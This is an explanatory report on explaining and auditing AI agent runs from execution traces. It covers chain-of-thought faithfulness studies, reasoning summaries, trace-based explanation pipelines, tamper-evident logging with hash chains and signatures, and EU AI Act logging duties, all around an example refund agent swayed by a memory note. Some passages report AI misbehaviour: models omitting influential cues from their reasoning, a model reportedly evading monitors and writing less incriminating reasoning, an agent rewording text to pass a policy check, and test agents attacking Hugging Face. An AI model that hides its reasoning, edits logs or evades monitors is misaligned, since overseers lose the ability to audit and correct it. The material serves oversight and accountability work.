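All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often for raw material than for a summary. Across the models, $U$ was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for cues from tools. An instruction to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because $U$ rose for cues in the user's message, so the reasoning had not become more informative.

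Note 17 reached the refund agent through a memory read, which is similar to a tool result, so it would not be surprising if the agent's reasoning never mentioned it. But the experiment covers opinions tailored to a user, not actions like refunds, and the researchers filled in the tool call themselves.

The measure may also count answers that matched the cue by coincidence. Each scenario has two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers that Gema and colleagues counted took the side the cue favoured. When a match was a coincidence, the model had not decided to follow the cue, so it had no such decision to record. If cues from tools influence models less, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches, which could explain part of the gap.

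### Checking the reasons against the decision and the record

A stated reason can also fail to support the decision that follows it. Yufeng Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker. In one set of games, the agent wrote down its estimated chance of winning, the minimum chance needed to justify a call, a rule for choosing an action, and its decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning in one hand, when it needed only 16.7% to call. It restated a rule that required it to raise, then chose to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

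Yufeng Wang could classify 653 of the Haiku decisions that differed from the reference action. In a third of them, the agent broke its own stated rule in this way, and 99.5% of those decisions were more cautious than the rule required. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut such cases from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. These violations made up only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's classifiable errors, so the problem varies by model.

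The agent's action almost always matched the decision it had just written. When the agent stated its decision on a separate line, the two differed in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases across three models. For two of the models, software that guessed the decision from phrases in the free text gave mismatch rates of 22% and 26%, because reasoning often mentions several options before settling on one. A developer who wants to check whether an agent does what it announces should therefore require the decision in a fixed format. A close match doesn't show that the stated reasons were the real ones, since a model could carry out the decision it wrote whatever had produced that decision.

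A trace also provides a way to check factual claims in the agent's reasoning. *A False Average* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to compare an agent's reasoning with its recorded commands and their outputs, looking for claims of actions the agent never took or results it never received. In the refund run, this check would flag "I confirmed with the courier that the parcel is lost", because the trace contains no call to the courier. It could not establish whether the delay or the ratings led to the refund, because both explanations are consistent with the record.

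### When the provider shows only a summary

Customers of some of the largest providers can no longer read a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* explains that the company does not expose the raw text and returns a summary only on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning, and no setting returns the original. Newer Claude models leave the thinking field empty by default. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full thinking and the later Claude 4 models as returning summaries.

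Summarizing a model's reasoning can also lose information. If the summary doesn't mention note 17, either the acting model never wrote about the note or the summarizing model left it out. The same uncertainty affects research. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* judges many recent models on their summaries, and warns that their scores are not directly comparable with scores from raw reasoning.

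The reasoning-summary field can be empty even when the model wrote reasoning. *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes summaries that were missing particularly when a request included tools, as nearly every agent request does. The reasoning-token count can still show that hidden reasoning exists.

Hidden reasoning also complicates replays. Anthropic returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the developer has to send it back unchanged with the tool's result. The server decrypts it for the model. An investigator who deletes note 17 and restarts the refund run at step 4 could be sending back reasoning from step 2 that discusses the note, with no way to read or edit it. Restarting at step 2 avoids this problem. An outsider also can't swap the reasoning between two histories, as the researchers did with the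 log files, because the server ignores any text a developer adds to a readable field that arrived empty.

Some Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, which developers can receive as readable text. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model writes that it has confirmed the cause of an expired login token and is editing a file to fix it. An investigator can check such an update against the recorded calls, but the reasons it gives are still the model's own account, like any other stated reasoning.

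### How far to rely on stated reasoning

The best argument for using stated reasoning is that it can reveal information missing from the rest of the trace. *Mind the GAP* looks for runs in which the agent acknowledges a risk in its reasoning but makes a forbidden tool call anyway. The tool span alone would show only the call. Reading the text also takes much less work than running dozens of replays, and the log-file experiment shows that the text can affect what an agent does.

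Reasoning can help with oversight even if it is an incomplete explanation. *Monitorability* is how well a reader or program can use the reasoning to detect something of interest, such as misbehaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether the reasoning predicts a model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether it reveals that an added influence changed the answer. Training models to write shorter reasoning usually reduced faithfulness but mostly preserved monitorability.

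Conversely, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a monitor can fail even when the reasoning closely reflects the model's internal activity, if the task is too difficult for the monitor to judge. Evidence that reasoning is faithful therefore doesn't show that a particular monitor will catch a problem.

How much the reasoning text adds also depends on the monitor and on where the cue appears. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna look for answers tailored to the user, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the full transcript, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73. The reasoning contributed only 0.010 to 0.019 of this when the cue was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.020 to 0.027 from the reasoning in every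 condition.

Newer models may also reveal less. In its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in tests that pushed it to do so.

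OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. It also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card, a longer safety document, which reports a decrease on OpenAI's standard monitorability tests too. OpenAI considers monitoring an additional layer of protection and stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

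Future designs could make the text even less informative. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' concern about looped Transformers, which reuse the same layers of a model several times. The experts feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning steps. They did not claim that the technique necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

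In the refund run, the model's stated reasoning is most useful for choosing what to test. If the model wrote "refunds get high ratings, so I will issue one", the investigator should begin by deleting note 17. If it wrote only about the delay, the investigator should test both the delay and the note.

### Building a report from the trace

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, developed a method for explaining a run to people who won't read its log. It produces a structured report, then a short narrative based on that report:

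1. Software converts the trace into a standard sequence of actions and observations. It keeps what the agent wrote or sent to a tool separate from what the tool returned.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that a reader can check separately.
3. At each step, a language model proposes whether the agent's next action treats each requirement as met. It also proposes evidence that the requirement is met. *Internal* evidence is text from the agent itself, such as a reflection or a tool input, and *external* evidence comes from the environment, such as a tool's output.
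4. Ordinary code discards any proposal that doesn't point to a suitable item in the trace. An optional check also tests whether the cited item establishes the requirement.
5. Code assigns a label based on the agent's behaviour and the two kinds of evidence.
6. A language model writes the narrative from the structured report alone.

There are eight possible labels:

| Agent acts as if the requirement is met | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
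|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

Vineis and colleagues count the last four as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. A genuine gap isn't a mismatch, because the agent has no evidence and doesn't act as if it had some.

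The pointers are the main safeguard. A language model still infers the relations behind the labels, but a reader can open the cited item and disagree with the model's judgement. With a narrative written directly from a long trace, the reader would first have to find the passage behind each sentence.

### One requirement in the refund run

The customer in the refund run asked only about a delayed parcel. Requirements based on that question might include "tell the customer where the parcel is", which the agent met using the order record. None would concern the refund, so the report might show no mismatch. To catch the problem, the shop has to include its own rule in the goal, for example that a refund is allowed only if the parcel is lost.

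With that requirement, the report would contain these entries:

| Latest information | Next action | Acts as if the parcel is lost | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 17 | Order lookup | No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| "Delayed, in transit" | Refund request | Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |

The narrative could then read: "The agent requested a refund as if the parcel were lost. The order system had reported the parcel as delayed and in transit, and the trace contains no evidence that it was lost." The shop's owner can check each part against the log.

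"As if" matters here because the label would be the same whether the model misread the status or ignored the rule because of the ratings. The report shows that the refund lacked support, but not what influenced it.

The labels also count an agent's own text as evidence, so a false statement can make the report look better. Suppose the model had written "the parcel is lost" before requesting the refund. That sentence would be internal evidence for the requirement, so the label would change from ungrounded to self-grounded, and the mismatch would disappear. The evidence fields also have no value for contradiction, so the report would not mark "in transit" as counting against the claim. For facts about the outside world, a shop would do better to require external evidence.

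### How well the reports matched human readings

Vineis and colleagues applied the method to 548 traces of agents answering questions. Three agents each attempted the same 116 questions from GAIA, and two of them also attempted 100 from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. They compared their pipeline with a direct approach, in which the same language model wrote a structured report or a narrative from the trace in a single step. Each approach had up to 20 attempts per trace. The pipeline always produced a result, while the direct approach failed to produce a narrative for 99 traces (18%), partly because some traces exceeded the model's input limit.

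To measure accuracy, people filled in the structured report by hand for 32 traces. The score was the share of requirements, counted at every step, that the software's report represented correctly. One wrong label or pointer to evidence made the whole entry an error. The pipeline averaged 0.816 and the direct approach 0.061. Part of this difference is probably due to the difficulty of filling in a detailed form for an entire run at once, since 74% of the directly written reports scored zero.

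The pipeline's accuracy also depended on what the traces recorded. It scored 0.904 and 0.842 on the two agents the researchers built, whose traces included tool calls and their results. It scored 0.644 on existing traces from a different agent, which mainly recorded the agent's internal reasoning. Because the agents differed, missing tool calls may not be the only reason for the lower score.

People also rated the narratives. A third version used the pipeline's narrator but gave it a structured report that a language model had written directly. The table shows the share of positive ratings, with "partially agree" counted as positive for faithfulness:

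| How the software wrote the narrative | Faithful to the trace | Complete | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Same narrator, directly written report | 87% | 48% | 55% |
| Directly from the trace | 54% | 73% | 31% |

The full pipeline and the direct narrative were both available for 26 traces. The pipeline received the higher overall rating on 22 of them and the same rating on the other four.

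People judged 73% of the direct narratives complete, but only 54% at least partly faithful. A narrative can therefore seem complete while describing the run incorrectly. In the third version, 90% of the narratives were faithful to the reports they were based on, but those reports often left out essential information. Checking a narrative only against its report wouldn't reveal what the report left out.

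### Automated judges of explanations

Reading hundreds of narratives takes people a long time, so Vineis and colleagues also used a language model, Muse-Spark-1.2-Contributor, as a judge. Its ratings were too high. Among the narratives scored by both people and the judge, it identified only 11 of the 33 that people rated as poor overall and 9 of the 25 they considered incomplete. It rated 83% of the narratives written directly from the trace as good overall, while people rated 22% of the same narratives as good.

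This leniency makes the difference between methods look smaller. On the four-point scale for overall quality, people rated the pipeline's narratives 1.35 points higher than the direct ones, while the judge's ratings on the larger set of traces differed by only 0.62. The judge still rated the pipeline higher, so its ratings can help compare methods, but they are a poor way to decide whether an explanation is good enough to give to a customer.

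The judge detected unfaithful narratives much better when it could compare them with the pipeline's structured report. It caught 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the trace. But the published agreement rates imply that it also rejected about 20 narratives that people had accepted, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It may have rejected some accurate narratives because they differed from the report, which was only about 82% accurate by the strict measure. The comparison also favours narratives written from that report.

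Judges can disagree about stated reasoning too. Gema and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna each check whether models had recorded a decision to tailor their answers. The two judges agreed substantially, scoring about 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and both found the gap between user messages and tool results. But GPT-5.6-Luna found recorded decisions more often for every model, so a single figure for how often a model discloses its reasons depends partly on which judge is used.

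Before using an automated judge, a shop can have people rate a sample of its own explanations, including some bad ones, and check how many of the bad ones the judge catches. This number is more informative than overall agreement because, if most explanations are good, a judge that approves everything will agree with people most of the time.

### What the ratings leave untested

All 548 traces come from question-answering tasks, where the requirements are usually clear from the question. Tasks such as running a customer-service desk involve rules that the user never mentions, as the refund run shows. The human ratings cover only 12 questions, each attempted by up to three agents, so the percentages could change considerably in a larger study.

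The people in the study rated the explanations but did not use them to make decisions. A shop owner might like a clear narrative and still miss an improper refund. To test whether the narrative helps, researchers could give it to some owners and the raw trace to others, then compare how many improper refunds each group finds and how long it takes them.

A report built from the trace also can't include an influence that nobody recorded. If the log contains only note 17's identifier, the report can show that the agent retrieved the note, but not that the note contained praise for refunds. Even a complete log doesn't establish the cause, because different executions can have the same evidence for their claims, as Wang and colleagues point out. An investigator who has replayed the run without the note can attach the resulting refund rates to the report.

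## Making a trace reliable as evidence

An explanation of the refund is only as reliable as the trace behind it. Developers who debug their own agent can usually trust its trace, but other readers may have reason to doubt it. Suppose the shop rents its agent from a software company that runs the agent and keeps the log. Under the contract, the company must pay for any refund that breaks the shop's rule. If one of its employees changed "delayed, in transit" to "lost" in the log, the refund would look justified and the company would owe nothing.

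The shop needs an *audit trail*, a record that someone other than its producer can check. Such a record has six properties that a debugging log often lacks:

| Property | What the shop must be able to establish | How a debugging log can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The record contains every action that matters | The software kept only a sample of runs |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed or removed anything since | An administrator can edit the database |
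| Authorship | Which system or person wrote each record | Anyone with the password can write under the agent's name |
| Reliable time | When each record came into existence | The timestamps come from the operator's own clock |
| Retention | The record still exists when a dispute begins | The storage deletes old spans automatically |
| Access | The shop can obtain and read the record | Only the operator's engineers can open it |

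### What "immutable" guarantees

Google Cloud's guide describes an agent trace as a "factual, immutable record" of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't explain what would prevent or reveal a change, and it mentions no hash, signature or retention period. It does describe access control for prompts and responses, which Google stores apart from the spans. Even if nobody can change a span, the shop would still need to know who can change or delete the stored prompts, because the prompt at step 4 contains the order status.

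Wang and colleagues surveyed observability and provenance systems and found no mention of tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the systems' descriptions. Some of those systems may have protections that their developers didn't write about. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found cryptographic protection or tamper-evidence in only two of the approaches they compared. Some vendors do claim to offer such protection. For example, Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes append-only, hash-chained logs of every tool call.

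Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance:

| Level | What protects the record | What the shop can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | Only the operator's own access controls | The company's log now contains this order status |
| Tamper-evident | A later change causes a mismatch that a reader can detect | The log already contained this status when the company committed to it |
| Attested | A signature or secure hardware also vouches for the record's source | A particular key holder or program produced this record |

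Higher assurance makes a trace better evidence of what happened, but not of what influenced or justified it. As Wang and colleagues point out, an attested trace can still contain a wrong inference. If a reviewer signs the judgement "the order status supports the refund", the signature shows who made that judgement, but the judgement may still be wrong.

### A hash chain with three records

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and even a small change gives a completely different one. With a good function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. In a *hash chain*, the software computes each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

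$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{record}_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means that the software joins the two pieces of text. The first record has no predecessor, so $h_0$ is an agreed starting value, such as the word "GENESIS". Here are three records from the refund run, with invented and shortened hashes:

| $i$ | Record | $h_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 5512: delayed, in transit | a91c |
| 2 | Refund of 40.00 requested for order 5512 | 5e07 |
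| 3 | Refund confirmed | c3d8 |

Suppose an employee changes record 1 to "Order 5512: lost". When the shop recomputes the first hash, it gets 70bf instead of a91c, so it knows something has changed. The employee could replace a91c with 70bf, but then the second hash would no longer match. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every later hash, which might change the last one from c3d8 to 18e2. This takes almost no time, because the method is public and requires no secret. The new chain is consistent, so the shop can detect the edit only if it, or someone it trusts, already has c3d8.

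Removing the last record is even easier. If the employee deletes record 3, the first two hashes still match because neither depends on later records. A shop would notice that the chain now ends at 5e07 only if it had already received c3d8, the hash for record 3.

Tests on agent logs found the same weakness. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a signed, chained log that revealed altered records and forged signatures but not deletions from the end, "because nothing records how long the chain should be". In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The hash chain revealed the tampering at nine positions but missed it at the last record, because no later record contained that record's hash. The 90% detection rate depends on which positions they chose, so it doesn't mean that one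 edit in ten would go unnoticed.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) says an auditor can recompute a hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. But to rule out truncation, the auditor also needs the latest hash or the expected length from a source the operator can't change.

A hash chain can't show that the software recorded every event. If the agent issued a refund through a route to the payment system that the recorder didn't cover, the log would omit the refund and every hash would still match. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. A chain also preserves any error in the original record, such as an incorrect entry of "lost".

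A user can legitimately change a record by going back to an earlier message and continuing from there, or by deleting part of a conversation. *VCT* (2026) points out that ordinary secure logs don't represent such branches and deletions. Without a record of them, an auditor could mistake a permitted deletion for tampering.

### Signatures and outside witnesses

A digital signature links a record to a key. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the agent company signs c3d8 and sends the signed hash to the shop, it can't plausibly present a different version of those three records later. One signature on the latest hash is enough, because that hash depends on every record before it.

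The shop has to receive the signed hash promptly. Otherwise the company, which holds the private key, could rewrite the log and sign the new version. Similarly, Nian and colleagues note that signing an old log protects it from then on but can't show that nobody changed it earlier.

An outside *timestamping authority* can provide better evidence of time than the company's own clock. It receives a hash of the record and returns a signed statement of the time it received it. This shows that the record existed by then, but not when the refund happened, since the company could write a record today about a refund made last week. *NovaFabric* (2026) applies signatures, trusted timestamps and a tamper-evident log to the record of a whole agent session. It describes these techniques as long established and claims novelty only for combining them.

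Anyone who holds the latest hash independently of the operator can act as a witness. A witness also makes it harder for the company to show the shop one log and an auditor another, which is called a fork. Each log can be a valid chain, so checking one alone doesn't show that the other exists. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested ten forks. Checking the chain without a witness detected none of them, while comparing it with hashes published outside the log detected all ten.

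They published their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. Their software combines 100 records into a *Merkle tree* by hashing each record, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. An auditor can use about seven other hashes to check that a record belongs to the batch, without reading the other 99 records. At the fees they assumed, publishing the hashes for 100,000 records would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it.

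Larger batches take less work but leave more of the log open to tampering. With one record per second and batches of 100, someone who took over the machine could alter up to 100 seconds of records that no witness had yet covered. With batches of 1,000, they could alter up to about 17 minutes of records.

A blockchain is useful mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a witness in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that if the parties have agreed on one, a timestamping authority or a shared public log may be cheaper and simpler, and that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. The shop and the agent company already have a contract, so they could name a witness in it. Whatever the method, the hashes have to leave the operator's control. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers its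 guarantee against tampering only if someone preserves and exports the hashes.

### Records kept by the tool's owner

No protection of the agent's log can show that it is complete, so the shop needs records from a system the agent company doesn't control, such as the payment company's own list of refunds. The shop can match each refund on that list to a tool call in the agent's log by order number, amount and time. A refund without a matching call means the log is incomplete. If the log shows a call but the list has no matching refund, the call may have failed before reaching the payment company, or the log entry may be false.

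*Mandato* (2026) plans a test of this kind. The researchers would deliberately interrupt the logging software while comparing the calls that reach the receiving service with the agent-side log. They would treat any call without a log record as a defect.

The payment company's list can't reveal a missing memory read or a changed order status in the agent's log. The shop runs the order system and could produce its own record that the status was "in transit", but the agent company could accuse the shop of editing that record. If the order system signed each response it sent, the agent company couldn't change "in transit" to "lost" without invalidating the signature, and the shop couldn't credibly deny the original response.

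### Attesting the recorder itself

Secure hardware can make it harder to bypass the recorder. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can issue a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, as future work, using such an environment to run the gateway that handles all tool calls. An auditor could then check that the gateway was running the published code. Someone could still defeat the check by stealing the key that signs these statements or by finding a route around the gateway.

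Such hardware has limited use for agents that call a model through a provider's API. *VET Your Agent* (2025) notes that attesting the model's computation would require the provider to change its servers, which is usually infeasible for large services. A cryptographic proof of the computation is another option, but *Agent-OSI* (2026) reports that generating one for a neural network takes orders of magnitude more time and memory than running the network. Its prototype used signed logs, which add very little overhead but don't prove that the computation was correct.

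### Approvals, blocked attempts and missing fields

The refund dispute might depend on who allowed the agent, months before the run, to issue refunds without a human check. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that covers a language model's whole life, from training data to deployment and incidents. In its three layers, software and people create records, an append-only store preserves them, and auditors search and verify them. Staff enter approvals, exceptions and formal statements in the same chain of records as the technical events, along with the person responsible, the reason and the scope.

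In one of their scenarios, a bank's mortgage assistant gives a customer advice that proves unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were in use and who approved them. Companies often keep this information in separate configuration files, tickets and emails. The proposed trail would bring it together, but the bank would still have to work out why this customer received this advice.

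Nian and colleagues point out that this trail covers training and deployment but not an agent's tool calls, retries and delegation. They propose a record of the agent's run that is protected against tampering and lets an auditor recover the actions, the surrounding phases of work, whether the agent complied with policy, and who was responsible.

An agent that sends an email after reading customer records illustrates why a trace needs to record the phases of an action. A policy check blocks the agent's first attempt, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether this was a normal run or an attempt to get around the policy.

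A policy check on the record has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the policy, or the record isn't enough to decide. Suppose every refund above 30.00 requires human approval. If the log has no field for approvals, it can't show whether the refund of 40.00 complied. Before anyone chooses what to record, the shop should therefore list the rules it will need to check. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" on which developers would disclose what their system records, which policies an auditor can check, how the log is protected, and what happens when logs are missing.

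They also tested a partial substitute for missing logs. As agents write, the software slightly changes their word choices in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, its agent-level accuracy was only about 22–24%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. The method can't check policies or repair an altered log, and developers must switch it on before the run.

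### How much time the protection takes

Nian and colleagues base their estimate of the running cost on a tool from their own group, which Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) presented in *AEGIS*. It intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. *Proof of Execution* (2026) measures a similar combination of permission checks and recording. The published times cover different amounts of work, so they don't rank the systems:

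| System | Work included in the time | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Writing one record with its hash | 48 microseconds (median) |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks for a request with one tool call | 174 microseconds (average) |
| *Proof of Execution* | Permission decision, recording and sealing for one execution | 2.7 milliseconds |
| Nian and colleagues | Interception, network round trip, risk and policy checks | 8.3 milliseconds (median) |

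In the test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a plain log took 20 microseconds per record, and the protected version added about 28. Each protected record took up 512 bytes instead of 272. Preparing a batch for the blockchain took about 30 milliseconds, but software can do this in the background. In *Proof of Execution*, sealing the record accounted for 0.8 of the 2.7 milliseconds. Ojewale and colleagues describe the overhead of their library as modest but give no measurement.

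The developers ran these tests themselves, several of them on a single machine. But the times are tiny compared with a model call, which usually takes seconds, so the added delay is a poor reason to leave a log unprotected. Somebody still has to manage the keys and make sure every tool call goes through the recorder.

### Privacy and later explanation

A detailed trace can contain customers' messages, confidential documents and passwords. An audit trail increases the risk of exposing them, because it lasts longer and more people may read it. Wang and colleagues note that keeping less data conflicts with tamper-evidence, since the operator may withhold or remove what a verifier needs to check. Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy measures would preserve enough detail for an audit.

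The main options affect later explanations in different ways:

| Choice | What an investigator can still explain |
|---|---|
| Redaction before recording | Anything that doesn't depend on the removed text |
| Separate encrypted storage | The full run while the content and keys exist, then only the recorded outline |
| Limited retention | The full run until the deletion date, then only what other records show |

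*Redaction* is clearly right for passwords and access keys, because a placeholder such as "payment key" is enough for an investigator. Deciding what else to remove is harder. If the software replaced the text of note 17 with "customer-service note", an investigator would lose the wording needed for a replay. A hash chain over the redacted log would show only that nobody had changed the redacted version.

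Ojewale and colleagues suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs that fewer people can open. But a plain hash doesn't always hide the text it was made from. If an order can have only five statuses, anyone with the hash can hash all five and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator keeps that value secret until an auditor needs it.

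*Separate encrypted storage* keeps the original text. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain contains a hash of each event's content and details such as the tool name and time, while the encrypted content is stored outside the chain. Each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys, decrypt those events and check their content against the hashes. Wang and colleagues suggest that committing only to the structure of a trace might be enough to reveal deleted or reordered steps. But without hashes of the content, a reader couldn't detect that someone had changed "in transit" to "lost".

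Encryption also lets the operator erase content by destroying its key, which leaves the chain intact. This is difficult in Bindschaedler and colleagues' design because the software derives each event's key from a batch key, and the batch key from a master secret. As they point out, deleting an event's key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again. The same is true of the batch key. An independent random key for each customer would make it easier to erase one customer's content without affecting the rest. The remaining outline might still show when the customer contacted the shop. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys satisfies data-protection law.

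*Limited retention* is the simplest option, but a deletion date based on the run's age can be too early for agents with memory. If the company deletes traces after 90 days, note 17 may still be in use after the traces of the two runs it came from are gone. The company could keep the source runs' traces for as long as any memory item derived from them is in use, but it would then hold those customers' data longer. When it deletes the oldest part of a chain, it should keep the last deleted record's hash so an auditor can still verify the rest.

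Someone also has to decide who can read the log. Ojewale and colleagues warn that companies could use such logs to surveil workers or users, and they want each access to be logged too. The shop should settle its right to the log in the contract, before there is a dispute. If the agent company can refuse access, the shop may have the right hash but no records to check against it.

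## How audits, laws and incident investigations use traces

The shop can secure access to the agent company's log through a contract. European law also requires logs for some AI systems. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest rules to *high-risk* systems, which include systems that screen job applicants, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and safety components of some regulated products. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but a similar agent that the shop used to reject job applications normally would be.

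### What the AI Act requires

The Act separates the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. In the text adopted in 2024, five provisions matter most for traces:

| Provision | Who is bound | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
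| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Article 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months |
| Article 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities and investigate them |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Explain certain decisions to the people they affect, on request |

Article 12 covers events that help people identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a hiring agent, so it doesn't expressly require the agent's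 logs to include the full prompt or the version of each memory item.

The shop must keep the logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. The shop has to keep only the logs "under its control", so if the agent company hosts the log and the shop can't download it, the shop may have nothing to keep.

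Under Article 73, a serious incident includes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

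The provider must also investigate, but before it informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction helps keep replays possible.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists by field, such as hiring and credit. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

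### Recording an event and explaining a decision

Suppose the hiring agent reads an application, retrieves a memory that "applicants with career gaps leave early", and calls a tool that rejects the applicant. A log of these three events could satisfy Article 12, but it would not show whether the memory influenced the rejection, or whether a career gap was a good reason to reject the applicant.

Article 73 requires a causal link between the system and the harm. A provider can establish that its agent unlawfully rejected hundreds of people without knowing which item in the prompt led to the rejections. It would probably have to identify that item to correct the system.

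Article 86 comes closest to requiring reasons, since an applicant who asks for the main elements of the decision wants more than a list of tool calls. But the article doesn't prescribe a method for establishing those reasons. The shop might copy the model's stated reasoning into its answer, although that text can be wrong about what influenced the decision. Replays with and without the sentence about career gaps would give the applicant a better-supported answer.

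These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. A 2026 amending law, known as the Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed by field and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 73 and 86 are in a different chapter from the logging duties, but both apply only to high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before those dates.

Standards bodies are working out what a log should contain. ISO/IEC members voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the standard had reached the final-draft stage by June, and that a related European draft, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment.

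The European draft covers how to log, how to choose relevant events through risk management, and which events a deployer needs for monitoring, according to the German engineering association VDE. It is meant to become a harmonised standard, so companies that follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The draft refers to the international standard, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as covering capabilities, requirements and an information model for "logging of events". A shared format for events would make audits easier.

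### Two records of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its records showed much of what had happened on its systems, but the agents' instructions and reasoning were in OpenAI's records.

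Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained, according to a news agency report in iTnews, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, says that agents had already communicated in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Based on that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A trace can serve as a warning only if a person or a program examines it in time.

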